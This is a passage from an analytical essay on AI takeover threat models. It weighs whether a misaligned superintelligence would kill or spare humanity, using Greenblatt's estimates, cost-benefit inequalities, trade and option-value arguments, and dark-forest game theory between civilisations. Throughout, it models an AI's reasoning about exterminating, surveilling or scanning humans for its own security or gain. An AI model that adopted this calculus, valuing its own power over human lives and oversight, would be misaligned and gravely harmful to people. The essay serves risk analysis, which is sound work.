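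Oliver Habryka, who also took part, suspects that an agent that reflected for long enough would see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. This is the attitude of the maximisers Cohen criticised. Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures however long they reflected, but nobody knows whether an AI would.

These objections weaken the case for a good future more than the case for survival. Several of the futures on the If Anyone Builds It site contain living humans, who may be unhappy or badly governed. Christiano claims that an AI would avoid outcomes its beneficiaries regard as equal to death, which requires much less of the AI than making them flourish. His claim fails only if the AI never consults them or doesn't care about their answer.

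### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations in notes that he calls low-effort, on a topic he calls very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, have taken effectively all power, and asks how many of the people alive at the time would die. Besides killing, he counts as death any forced change that the victim would consider as bad as dying or that would make them an extremely different person. He defines extinction as every human dying as a result of the takeover within 300 years of it.

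He considers the AI's industrial expansion first. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone else, such as a distant civilisation, would reward it. If it does, he thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation is not enough. He therefore puts the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices at around 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive, which improves the odds a little.

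A small motivation could fail if the AI is impatient, meaning that it values what it gets soon much more than what it gets later. Greenblatt's estimate of how much an AI would lose by delay assumes that it hardly minds waiting, but an AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of the value of everything it hoped for by waiting a month. That is about four million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, because much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to make deals with humans.

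A small motivation could also fail if several AIs were racing one another and none could risk slowing down. Or the AI might never act on it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor priorities that take very few resources but have little to do with their main work, though an AI might be better at it.

An AI might also kill large numbers of people to improve its chances of taking control or keeping it, and failed attempts by other AIs to take control could kill many more. Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, for its own sake. Humans appear everywhere in its training, so it might acquire some strange preference about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but not negligible.

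| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people on average | 15% |
| Struggle for control | About 25% of people on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |

From these he estimates about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of deaths and brings it to about half of all living people.

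These figures are one person's judgements. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and he later lowered this to about 20 per cent. Christiano's guess that a takeover has about an even chance of killing billions is close to Greenblatt's, but the two share many assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The analysis is most useful for separating the causes. A slight concern for humans protects them reasonably well from an AI's factories, but Greenblatt thinks it would do little to protect them in a fight.

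### Cheap upkeep and a dangerous neighbour

Soares argues that an AI might see humans as a danger even after becoming far stronger than them. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival.

The inequality V + I ≥ C + pL shows how much this matters. Let one unit be a billionth of everything the AI hopes to gain. Suppose that human upkeep takes 1 unit (C = 1), and that the AI values human survival at 1,000 units (V = 1,000) but has no other use for humans (I = 0). Suppose also that a rival would take half of the AI's future, a loss of 500 million units (L). The probabilities (p) below are invented.

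| Situation | V | C | Chance of a rival | pL | Humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can still build a rival | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | No |
| The AI's position is secure | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | Yes |

While humans can still build a rival, that danger outweighs their upkeep by a factor of 500,000. The AI would keep humans only if it valued them at more than 500,000 units, or a two-thousandth of its whole future. An AI that valued them at 1,000 units would spare them only if the chance of a rival were below about one in 500,000.

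The AI's position might not stay insecure for long. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Humanity's survival could therefore depend on a fairly short period when the AI could kill people but could not yet safely ignore them. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths when the AIs that take over are less powerful, since they would find it harder to win without killing.

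An AI could instead watch people and stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks dismantling humanity would be much easier than detecting every attempt by clever people to evade the surveillance. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use few resources compared with the food and energy that the human uses. Shulman's reply is convincing if the AI already controls the planet's infrastructure, but much less so if it is still fighting for control and has no such police force.

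The sum also leaves out that killing people could backfire, and Greenblatt notes that an AI might do better by sparing people while it still needs their help. In that case, an insecure AI may have practical reasons to hold back even though its concern for humans is too weak to restrain it.

An AI at war with other AIs could lose more by keeping humans alive. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay would barely change the total resources the AIs could eventually obtain, but it could greatly affect which of them gets those resources. An AI that expected to lose half its future by falling behind would count the loss from slowing down for humans as up to 500 million units instead of one.

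### What the ants would want

Christiano's advice to consult the people one is helping works best when they can understand what is on offer. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers what might happen when they can't, through seven short imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. These humans are trying to do what the ants themselves would want, which goes far beyond sparing them.

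In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study the world. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In another, the humans have more freedom, but they are driven by the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms so that they can release them next to the ants' colonies and kill them, and some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would rather have no humans at all, but they can't object to the arrangement because they can't understand what a farm is.

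Three of the memoirs describe humans who learn about a deadly fungus but aren't allowed to make full use of what they know. One group can only carry on with its usual tasks. Another can give the ants information but can't act on it, and ants can't understand an explanation of infectious disease. The third can only do things that an ant would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the colony but never makes an antifungal drug. None of the three groups stops the fungus.

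The humans in the sixth memoir can do almost anything, but they must never alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories that work on keeping the ants safe, while the ants remain on Earth exactly as they were. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even in slightly different hills. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would have to be a very different creature.

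In four of the seven stories, disease kills many ants even though the humans are devoted to them. Great concern may therefore fail to keep a weaker party alive if the protector can act only in ways the weaker party understands. A protector without that limit may have to decide for itself what the weaker party wants.

Humans have an important advantage over ants, because we can say that we don't want to be killed, moved or altered, and a superintelligence would understand us. Conitzer also allows that AI may not be as far above us as we are above ants, and that we might settle for some of the outcomes he describes. The sacred Ant Hill would be a very good outcome for anyone who mainly feared extinction.

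The simplest request humans could make is to be left alone. But an AI that granted it completely would leave them free to build a rival, and that danger could lead even an AI that cared about them a little to kill them. A cautious, pseudokind AI would be more likely to let people live as they liked but forbid them to build another superintelligence. Shulman thinks it could do this with few resources, without confining humans to the solar system or holding back the rest of their technology. Many people might accept those terms, but they could not enforce them if the AI later changed its mind.

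## Practical reasons to keep others in existence

An AI that cared nothing for humans would set V at zero, so it would spare them only if their usefulness, I, outweighed their upkeep and the danger they posed. Several people have written directly to such an AI to persuade it that humans are useful enough to spare. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses even an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and argues that sparing humans is in its interest and would take very little of its resources. Miller and three co-authors published a similar letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), which Chakrabarti (2025) revised and expanded. Chakrabarti hopes that developers will train future AIs on text that includes the letter.

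An AI would know that the people writing these letters badly wanted it to agree. But it could check their arguments for itself, and their motives wouldn't make a sound argument any weaker.

### Something to learn from

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that almost any superintelligence would want to keep humanity as a source of information. Whatever its goal, an agent does better if it understands the world more accurately, so it has a reason to keep learning. The essay treats learning as compression, which means finding patterns that let a mind store a lot of experience in a short form. To find new patterns, the agent needs complicated things it did not make. Stars and gas planets are fairly simple, while life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source of complexity. An agent that destroyed them would lose the information it had not yet learned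 from them.

According to the essay, a paperclip-making AI would have a practical reason to study human culture. It might one day meet another AI, spreading through space from the opposite direction, that wants only to make screwdrivers, and any pattern the paperclip maker had learned might help it win.

On this view the AI would also interfere with humans as little as possible, because interference would spoil the evidence. After escaping from its laboratory and making itself safe, it would spread through the rest of the universe but leave the Earth and its surroundings alone. It would keep some form of presence there to watch, and people might never know that it had escaped.

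The essay cites our sterilising of Mars probes and our protection of isolated islanders from contact as a sign that powerful agents come to value undisturbed complexity. The probes are a good example, because scientists want to be sure that any life they find on Mars did not arrive on a probe. The islanders are a weaker example, because people who want to leave them alone usually mention the islanders' health and wishes, not what anthropologists might learn.

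The essay's weakest premise is that an agent learns nothing new from its own simulations. Its example is a program playing chess against itself, which only works out the implications of rules it already has. But working out the implications of what one knows can be extremely useful. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and became far better than any human by playing itself.

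An AI could also scan people's brains and libraries and run a simulation from the results. The scans would be full of patterns it had not yet found, and it could study them for as long as it liked while using the Earth for something else. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the AI could keep the information and destroy the people.

In a related objection, one reader of the essay questioned why a society of happy, undisturbed humans would be the best way to arrange matter to produce surprises. An AI might get more from enslaved humans, an obedient engineered species or some chaotic machine. The author replied that meddling contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. That is a reasonable answer to the suggestion of slavery, but it doesn't help against scanning, because the data would be clean if the AI scanned everyone before they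 knew about it.

The AI might not need to scan everyone. With a random sample of 10,000 people, it could estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within about one percentage point. But a sample that size would have about a 99 per cent chance of missing an idea that only one person in a million has. Chakrabarti writes that a few people among billions produce startling insights or works of art, and that the rest sustain the civilisation in which this can happen. The information argument therefore protects large numbers of people only if the AI wants rare ideas that it could not easily come up with itself.

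A living civilisation also keeps producing new ideas. An AI that doubted the accuracy of its simulation would have a reason to keep the original for comparison. Chakrabarti suggests that an AI could also study humans to prepare for meeting aliens that had evolved and lived in groups, if it expected to meet any.

### Keeping the option open

The letters also make the more modest argument that even if an AI has no use for humans now, it may discover one later, when it knows more. If it has already destroyed them, it may be unable to bring them back. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

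Suppose that keeping humans takes 1 unit of an AI's resources, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that it later finds a use for them worth 1,000 units. Keeping them gains it 9 units on average. If it could never bring them back, destroying them would gain it nothing, so it should keep them. But if it could store a full record of humanity for 0.01 units and rebuild from the record for 50 when needed, destroying them would gain it 9.49 units on average, and it would no longer have this reason to keep them.

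| Plan | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans alive | 1% × 1,000 − 1 | 9.00 |
| Store a record and rebuild if needed | 1% × (1,000 − 50) − 0.01 | 9.49 |
| The same, but rebuilt humans are less useful | 1% × (900 − 50) − 0.01 | 8.49 |

Keeping only a record is the better plan in the second row because the AI will probably never need to rebuild humans. Chakrabarti anticipates this objection and replies that resurrection would probably take a lot of resources, and that resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. In the third row, distrust makes resurrected humans a tenth less useful, which is enough to make keeping people alive the better plan. A one-in-ten chance that the rebuilding failed would have the same effect. The argument for keeping people alive therefore depends on how reliable the AI's technology is, and it might not convince an AI that was already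 very good at copying and rebuilding things.

Another difficulty is that the AI might later find a use for anything, including every beetle and boulder on Earth, and it cannot both keep them all and use their atoms. It needs some reason to think that humans are more likely to be useful than whatever it would build in their place. Chakrabarti suggests that it might discover a universal morality that values biological life. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an AI that wanted only paperclips could discover such a morality and have no interest in following it.

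Option value also protects rather few people. A hostile reply with the same title as the letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, accepts that some of the letter's arguments are valid reasons to keep some humans around, but argues that there is no need to keep anywhere near as many as there are now. One reader of the original letter worried that it might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering, because an AI that kept humans only in case they turned out to be useful would have no reason to give them lives worth living.

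### Curiosity

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed making AI safe by making it as curious as possible. He expected that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is interesting, just as Earth is much more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Musk's AI would want knowledge for its own sake, unlike the paperclip maker, but it would still value humans only as a source of knowledge.

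The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that fruit flies fascinate plenty of researchers, and that such curiosity "rarely ends well" for the insects. A curious AI, he argues, might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest.

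The AI could also lose interest in humans. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying contented humans, the AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizard-people.

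Much depends on what "interesting" means. If the AI measured interest by unpredictability, it would prefer random noise to people, because a thousand coin tosses are harder to predict than a thousand letters of a novel. The complexity essay avoids this problem by valuing patterns that an agent can learn, which coin tosses lack. But once such an agent had learned the patterns in something, it would lose interest, so humans would hold its attention only while they kept changing in ways it could not foresee.

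Many biologists campaign to save the animals they study, which Musk could cite as evidence that curiosity often makes people protective. But most of those biologists also care about the animals, and one who cared only about data might be content with tissue samples and video recordings. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, argues more generally that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

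Nobody knows how to give an AI the right sort of curiosity. Alexander points out that an AI rewarded for exploring, such as by uncovering lost Mayan cities or sending probes to the moons of Neptune, might have learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system. It could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling the right curiosity is about as hard as instilling human values. If so, developers might as well aim for human values, which would protect people even if the AI found them boring. Alexander does like the idea of an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as it wants other things too.

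### Trade

You can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using the idea now called *comparative advantage*. Each side should make the things for which it gives up the least of other goods, and buy the rest.

Suppose that an AI and a human town can both make machine parts and survey wildlife. In a day, the AI can make 1,000 parts or complete 100 surveys, while the town can make 10 parts or complete 5 surveys. The AI is better at both jobs, but each survey takes it as long as making 10 parts, while a survey takes the town only as long as making 2. If they trade at 5 parts per survey, the town can spend the day doing 5 surveys and exchange them for 25 parts, instead of making 10 parts itself. The AI gives 25 parts for surveys that would have taken it as long as making 50, so it gains 25 parts a day.

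Ricardo's principle shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. The town uses land, sunlight and metal that the AI could make into parts, and the number of parts it forgoes is the town's upkeep, or C in the sum. If the upkeep is 20 parts a day, the AI does better by trading with the town than by destroying it. If it is 40, destroying the town is better than trading, but forced labour is better still, because the AI would get all 5 surveys, which save it 50 parts' worth of work, and give nothing in return. If the upkeep is 200, the AI gains more by destroying the town, even if it could get the surveys for free.

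The AI's own progress makes this worse. If it becomes ten times as productive at everything, it still gives up 10 parts for each survey, so it still gains 25 parts a day from trade. But it can now make ten times as much from the town's resources, so the upkeep rises from 20 to 200, even though the town is as productive as before. Much the same happened to farm horses. After tractors arrived, they could pull as well as ever, but their work was often no longer worth their feed.

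Trade gives much better protection early on, when an AI has few machines of its own. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021), Turchin tells a young AI that cooperating with humans will only increase its chances of achieving any goal it may have. That may well be true of an AI that depends on people to run its power stations and repair its computers. But he also describes how an AI could pay employees of a DNA-synthesis company to do small jobs, then combine their work into a virus that could kill many people, and the employees might not know what they were helping to make.

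Chakrabarti offers a reason for an AI to respect humans' property even after it no longer needs their work. Unless it is certain that it will always be dominant, it may want other powerful agents to respect its own property, and leaving humans theirs could show those agents that it is a safe partner. The letter adds that stronger civilisations might judge the AI by how it had treated us. But a singleton would have nobody to reassure, and an AI with rivals might respect only the property of those who could defend it, just as colonial powers often kept their agreements with one another more carefully than their treaties with the peoples they colonised.

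### Second opinions and plural values

A mind has trouble finding its own blind spots. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, another open letter, gives this as its first reason for a superintelligence to keep humans, who might notice errors it could not. Chakrabarti likewise suggests preserving different ways of thinking, in case human thinking complements the AI's.

Suppose an AI is about to carry out a plan that has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw it has missed. An identical copy of the AI would miss the same flaw. If humans think differently enough to have a one-in-ten chance of catching it, they reduce the danger to 0.9 per cent. That reduction is worth a thousandth of the AI's whole future, a million times the one billionth needed for the humans' upkeep.

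However, humans might not understand the plan at all, and so might catch none of its mistakes. The letter asks the AI to improve human minds as far as it considers safe, but people who understood the AI well enough to find its mistakes might also be able to exploit them. The AI could instead design its own critics, but these might inherit its blind spots because it would choose how to build them, whereas humans evolved without its help. Even if the AI had this reason to keep humans, it would need only enough of them to check its work, and they might not stay recognisably human.

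Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes what looks like a stronger claim, that a flexible intelligence needs many different values. Animals have many partly independent ways of telling good from bad, such as taste, pain and fear, rather than a single scale for rating every possible action. These hold one another in check. An animal approaching food may ignore a faint fear until it hears a twig crack, when the fear takes over and the animal runs.

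Heylighen thinks that a mind with a single goal would be overwhelmed by having to work out how every possible course of action affected that goal. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe, and in real life the possibilities are unlimited. A mind with many values can ignore most of them because its values direct its attention to what is relevant. In his view, language models pick up such values from human writing, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh. He considers it astronomically unlikely that an AI obsessed with one goal could gain the power to exterminate humanity.

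Chess is an awkward example for him because chess programs, whose only goal is to win, beat world champions while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. An AI could likewise be dangerous without finding the best possible plan.

Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence needs plural values, a single mind can hold all of them. An agent could love music, fear death and enjoy mathematics while being the only living thing in its galaxy. Humans have the mixture of values he describes, and he notes that our history is full of wars and power struggles. Conversely, an agent with one goal might keep a thousand other species because they were useful to it. His argument gives an agent a reason to preserve others only if concern for them is among its values. In that case they have final value to it, which is a matter for V and not for I.

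Heylighen gives a practical reason to keep humans when he discusses where knowledge comes from. Language models learned from texts that record what billions of people found out over millennia by acting in the world. He thinks the models have already absorbed most of this and will gain less and less from going over it again. To learn more, they need people to keep gathering evidence, with the help of AI, robots and instruments, and he doubts any AI could do this alone. This is a reason to keep a large, active civilisation instead of a sample or a scan, though it would weaken if AIs could run their own laboratories and expeditions. Heylighen also warns against letting AIs copy themselves, because evolution could then give them values of their own and they might compete with humans for electricity.

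### When danger cancels usefulness

These reasons differ in how many people they protect and in how long they last.

| Reason | How many people | In what form | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A sample, or everyone if rare ideas matter | Undisturbed, or as a scan | The AI has a good enough copy |
| Option value | Enough to start again from | Alive, or as a record | The AI can rebuild them cheaply and reliably |
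| Curiosity | As many as the AI wants to study | Free, captive or simulated | Something else is more interesting |
| Trade | Those whose work is worth more than their upkeep | Working, freely or by force | Machines make better use of the same resources |
| Second opinions | Enough to check the AI's plans | Well informed, perhaps altered | The AI has better critics, or fears the human ones |

Danger can end any of these reasons sooner. The complexity essay ranks learning below self-preservation and assumes that humans do not threaten the AI's survival. Option value is even easier to outweigh. In the example above, keeping humans alive gained the AI 9 units. If a unit is a billionth of the AI's future, and a rival built by humans would take half of that future, then a chance of about one in 56 million that humans build one is enough to cancel the gain.

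An AI preparing for war with a rival that humans had nothing to do with would have more use for information, workers and critics, but also for the land humans occupy and the energy they use. Humans would be safer only if they contributed more to the war than machines built from the same resources could.

When humans are the threat, an AI is likely to need them most at the time when they are most able to harm it. The figures below are invented and use the same units, and V is set to zero.

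| Stage | I | C | Chance of a rival | pL | Humans spared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on human workers | 600,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| It has its own factories | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | No |
| It is secure | 10 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | Yes |

Humans would survive the middle stage only if they remained useful until the AI felt safe, or if it had some other reason to spare them. Even in the last stage, an AI that didn't care about humans would prefer a scan of them to living people if the scan gave it nearly everything it wanted from them.

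## When mutual fear leads to attack

When an agent faces an equal rival, the danger p depends partly on how dangerous the agent seems to the rival, because the rival is making the same decision about the agent. The more each side thinks the other might attack out of fear, the more reason it has to fear the other. Two civilisations that would both prefer peace can therefore end up at war.

### The trap

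Scholars of war call this a *Hobbesian trap*, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people living without a government would attack one another partly out of fear. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) gives an example from the years after the Second World War, when many Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. Attacking first to prevent an expected attack is called *pre-emption*.

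Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, describes the trap as a game between two civilisations that have found each other. Each can wait or strike. If a strike fails, the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that destruction is a loss of 100, that launching a strike costs 2, and that strikes succeed 80 per cent of the time. On average, one side can then expect these results:

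| | The other side waits | The other side means to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −80 |
| Strike first | −18 | −18 |

The 18 is the 2 for launching plus an average loss of 16 from retaliation, since the strike has a 20 per cent chance of failing and the reply then has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding.

If both sides expect peace, both wait, and if both expect war, both strike. In either case, neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Striking first is the better choice once the chance that the other side will strike exceeds 22.5 per cent (18 ÷ 80). A civilisation that had no idea what its neighbour would do, and so put the chance at 50 per cent, would strike. Game theorists call the choice that does better against even odds *risk-dominant*.

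If strikes succeed only 30 per cent of the time, waiting loses 30 when the other side strikes, and striking first loses 23. A civilisation would then have to be about 77 per cent sure of an attack before it struck, so waiting is risk-dominant. The danger depends much less on how terrible destruction would be than on how often strikes succeed. However large the loss from destruction, the threshold of 22.5 per cent in the first case can't fall below 20 per cent, because a failed strike also risks destruction.

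These figures make striking look better than it is. They are based on each side's strike landing before the other side launches, which can't be true of both. If the other civilisation has already launched its missiles, destroying it doesn't stop them.

### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagined the trap between civilisations in space in *The Dark Forest* (2008). A sociologist in the novel takes as axioms that survival is a civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same. He adds that civilisations can't be sure of one another's intentions (the "chain of suspicion") and that a weak civilisation may suddenly become a strong one (the "technological explosion"). He concludes that every civilisation is like a hunter in a dark forest, who must keep quiet and shoot anyone he finds. The *dark forest hypothesis*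 is that the real universe works this way, which would explain why we haven't seen any aliens.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, applies the hypothesis to alien AIs, which he thinks are the kind of advanced civilisation we are most likely to meet. In one of his two simple games, Earth decides whether to broadcast its existence, and aliens who hear the broadcast can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. In the other, aliens who leave Earth alone give it the chance to destroy them later. In these games, Earth does best to stay silent and the aliens do best to attack.

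However, the payoffs in these games make that conclusion almost inevitable. Strikes always work and carry no penalty, and neither side gains anything from peaceful contact. Naudé mentions that an attacker would be careful in case its strike gave away its position, but the games don't include this risk.

Ou shows that the novel's two axioms don't imply the dark forest. Two civilisations that put survival first and share a finite universe could still live in peace if they could check each other's intentions, if somebody enforced their agreements, if strikes usually failed, or if they lived close enough to deal with each other often. The sociologist's conclusion therefore also requires that civilisations can hide, that a first strike is usually decisive, and that nobody can communicate reliably. Ou's calculations don't use the axiom about finite matter.

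Ou also separates hiding from striking. Hiding makes sense on fairly weak assumptions. Suppose broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of discovery by 1 percentage point, and discovery raises its chance of destruction by 10 percentage points. Broadcasting then adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction, which is too much for a civilisation that values survival far above anything it could gain from contact. Striking makes sense only if it is likely enough to succeed.

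A civilisation that places more value on contact might take the risk. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a universe in which some civilisations want to talk and others want to exploit us, and concludes that we should send messages some of the time, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate could be extremely small, but there are so many stars to try that the model still supports sending some messages.

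### How far fear spreads

In a largely peaceful universe, even a few aggressors might frighten the other civilisations into war. The following example is invented, but its equation has the same form as one of Ou's. A share h of civilisations always attacks. Each of the others, the peaceful civilisations, loses 1 if it is attacked. It also loses something if it attacks, and this loss may be moral or practical and differs between civilisations. A peaceful civilisation attacks when x, the chance that its neighbour will attack it, is greater than its loss from attacking.

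Suppose first that these costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of peaceful civilisations with a cost below x is then x itself, so

x = h + (1 − h)x

This simplifies to hx = h, so if h is above zero, x must be 1 and everyone attacks. If h is 1 per cent, the aggressors frighten into attacking the 1 per cent of peaceful civilisations whose costs are below 0.01, which raises x to 1.99 per cent. This increase frightens a few more into attacking, and so on. After about 70 rounds, half of all civilisations attack, and after about 460 rounds, 99 per cent do.

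Now suppose that the costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Only half as many peaceful civilisations have a cost below any given x, so

x = h + (1 − h)x/2, which gives x = 2h/(1 + h)

If h is 1 per cent, x is about 2 per cent, so fear roughly doubles the number of attackers and then stops spreading. Half of the peaceful civilisations have costs above 1 and wouldn't strike even if certain that an attack was coming.

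The last row below shows what happens if no peaceful civilisation has a cost under 0.1.

| Costs of striking | Attackers if h is 1% | If h is 10% | If h is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 1% | 10% | 90% |

If everyone is at least slightly reluctant to attack, a few aggressors don't frighten others into attacking too. But that reluctance gives much less protection when aggressors are common. If all peaceful civilisations were alike and had the 22.5 per cent threshold from the first table, either none of them would attack or all of them would.

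An earlier version of Ou's essay claimed that even the smallest fear grows until everyone is certain of attack. Ou withdrew that claim in September 2026 because it is true only if costs are spread as in the first row. Nobody knows how costs are spread among real civilisations, or whether any exist besides ours.

### Messages without a shared context

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that two civilisations probably couldn't escape the trap by communicating. They rely on the view, influential among philosophers of language, that words get their meaning from how people use them. You can learn an unknown language by living with its speakers and watching what they do when they speak. But a radio message from another star comes without that context, and a reply may take centuries. If the two civilisations can't understand each other, fear may push them towards the risk-dominant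 choice, and they may destroy each other.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact with an alien civilisation is an underestimated threat to humanity's existence. They would treat the location of such a civilisation as an *information hazard*, knowledge that is dangerous to spread, because anyone who had it could make contact fairly easily.

The Hobbesian trap requires no wish to conquer, so it differs from the danger people usually take from the European conquest of the Americas. *Place Your Bets*, an article about their argument, points out that the Europeans came intending to subjugate and exploit, which may not be true of aliens, and that first contact is much more likely to be by radio than by fleet.

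Translation may not be the main obstacle, though. Kuusela and Roy suggest that a simple message like "I am not a threat" might be understood even if a full translation were impossible. But a hostile civilisation would send the same message, so understanding the message wouldn't show that it was true. Ou suggests that a civilisation could prove its goodwill by doing something a hostile one would be unwilling to do, such as irreversibly destroying its own weapons or giving away valuable technology. Its neighbour would still have to be sure, from light years away, that it had no other weapons.

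### Reasoning about another's reasoning

Kuusela and Roy tested the trap by simulating two civilisations that cannot communicate. Each civilisation's technology grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a more advanced civilisation can see and strike further. At each step, one civilisation, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds, takes effect at once and returns the victim's technology to its starting level.

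Each civilisation counts its own destruction as a loss of 1. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1, mostly because it thinks attacking is wrong. The civilisations also differ in how deeply they reason. At level 1, a civilisation assumes the other acts at random. At level 2, it assumes the other reasons at level 1 and works out what such a civilisation would do.

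When attacking brought even a slight reward, about half of all actions were attacks, usually repeated ones by a strong civilisation against a weak one. When it brought neither reward nor penalty, about a quarter of actions were attacks. Attacks were rare when they carried a penalty.

The most revealing tests involved a strong civilisation that believed a weaker one might overtake it.

| The strong civilisation | What it assumes about the other | How often it attacks |
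|---|---|---|
| Selfish, level 1 | It acts at random | Always |
| Universalist, level 1 | It acts at random | More often as it becomes surer of being overtaken |
| Selfish, level 2 | It reasons and is selfish | Always |
| Universalist, level 2 | It reasons and is universalist | Never |
| Universalist, level 2 | It reasons, with a 50% chance that it is selfish | Up to about 23% of the time |

A level 1 universalist attacks because a neighbour that acts at random might destroy it once strong enough. In this case, deeper reasoning removes that fear. A level 2 universalist realises that a rational neighbour with the same values would gain nothing by attacking after overtaking it, because it could no longer threaten the neighbour.

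The trap of mutual fear returned when the universalist doubted its neighbour's values. A selfish neighbour might well attack once it was stronger, so the universalist sometimes attacked first. Deeper reasoning can therefore make the trap worse, because a level 1 reasoner never considers its neighbour's motives and so can't fear them in this way.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Kuusela and Roy didn't test level 1 reasoners with the same doubts, so they didn't show that level 2 reasoners attack more often. The margin of error on the 23 per cent is almost 25 percentage points either way, so the true rate might be close to zero. The weaker civilisation's behaviour changed more clearly. It hid about 30 to 50 per cent of the time when the two civilisations were unsure of each other's values, but no more than 8 per cent of the time when both knew they were universalists.

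### Witnesses nobody has seen

These games have only two players, but Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more we hadn't found. They think this would suggest that something prevents civilisations from attacking us, presumably because one would otherwise have done so already. If both sides in a first contact reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back, and they would avoid the trap. Civilisations might hold back because they fear punishment by unseen witnesses or share a norm against striking first.

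One weakness of this argument is that our survival may only show that nobody has noticed us. Our radio signals have travelled little more than a hundred light years. But in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith says he thinks hiding is much harder than the hypothesis requires. He points out that space is mostly transparent, so a civilisation with good telescopes doesn't have to wait for a message. It might see large structures or machines that give off a lot of energy, though seeing details a centimetre across from ten light years away would take a set of linked telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit. It could also send probes to look more closely.

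Smith argues that if powerful civilisations wanted to destroy everyone else, they could examine every star and do it. Our survival suggests that they aren't doing so. His objection helps Jebari and Asker, because our survival is better evidence of restraint if others could have found us.

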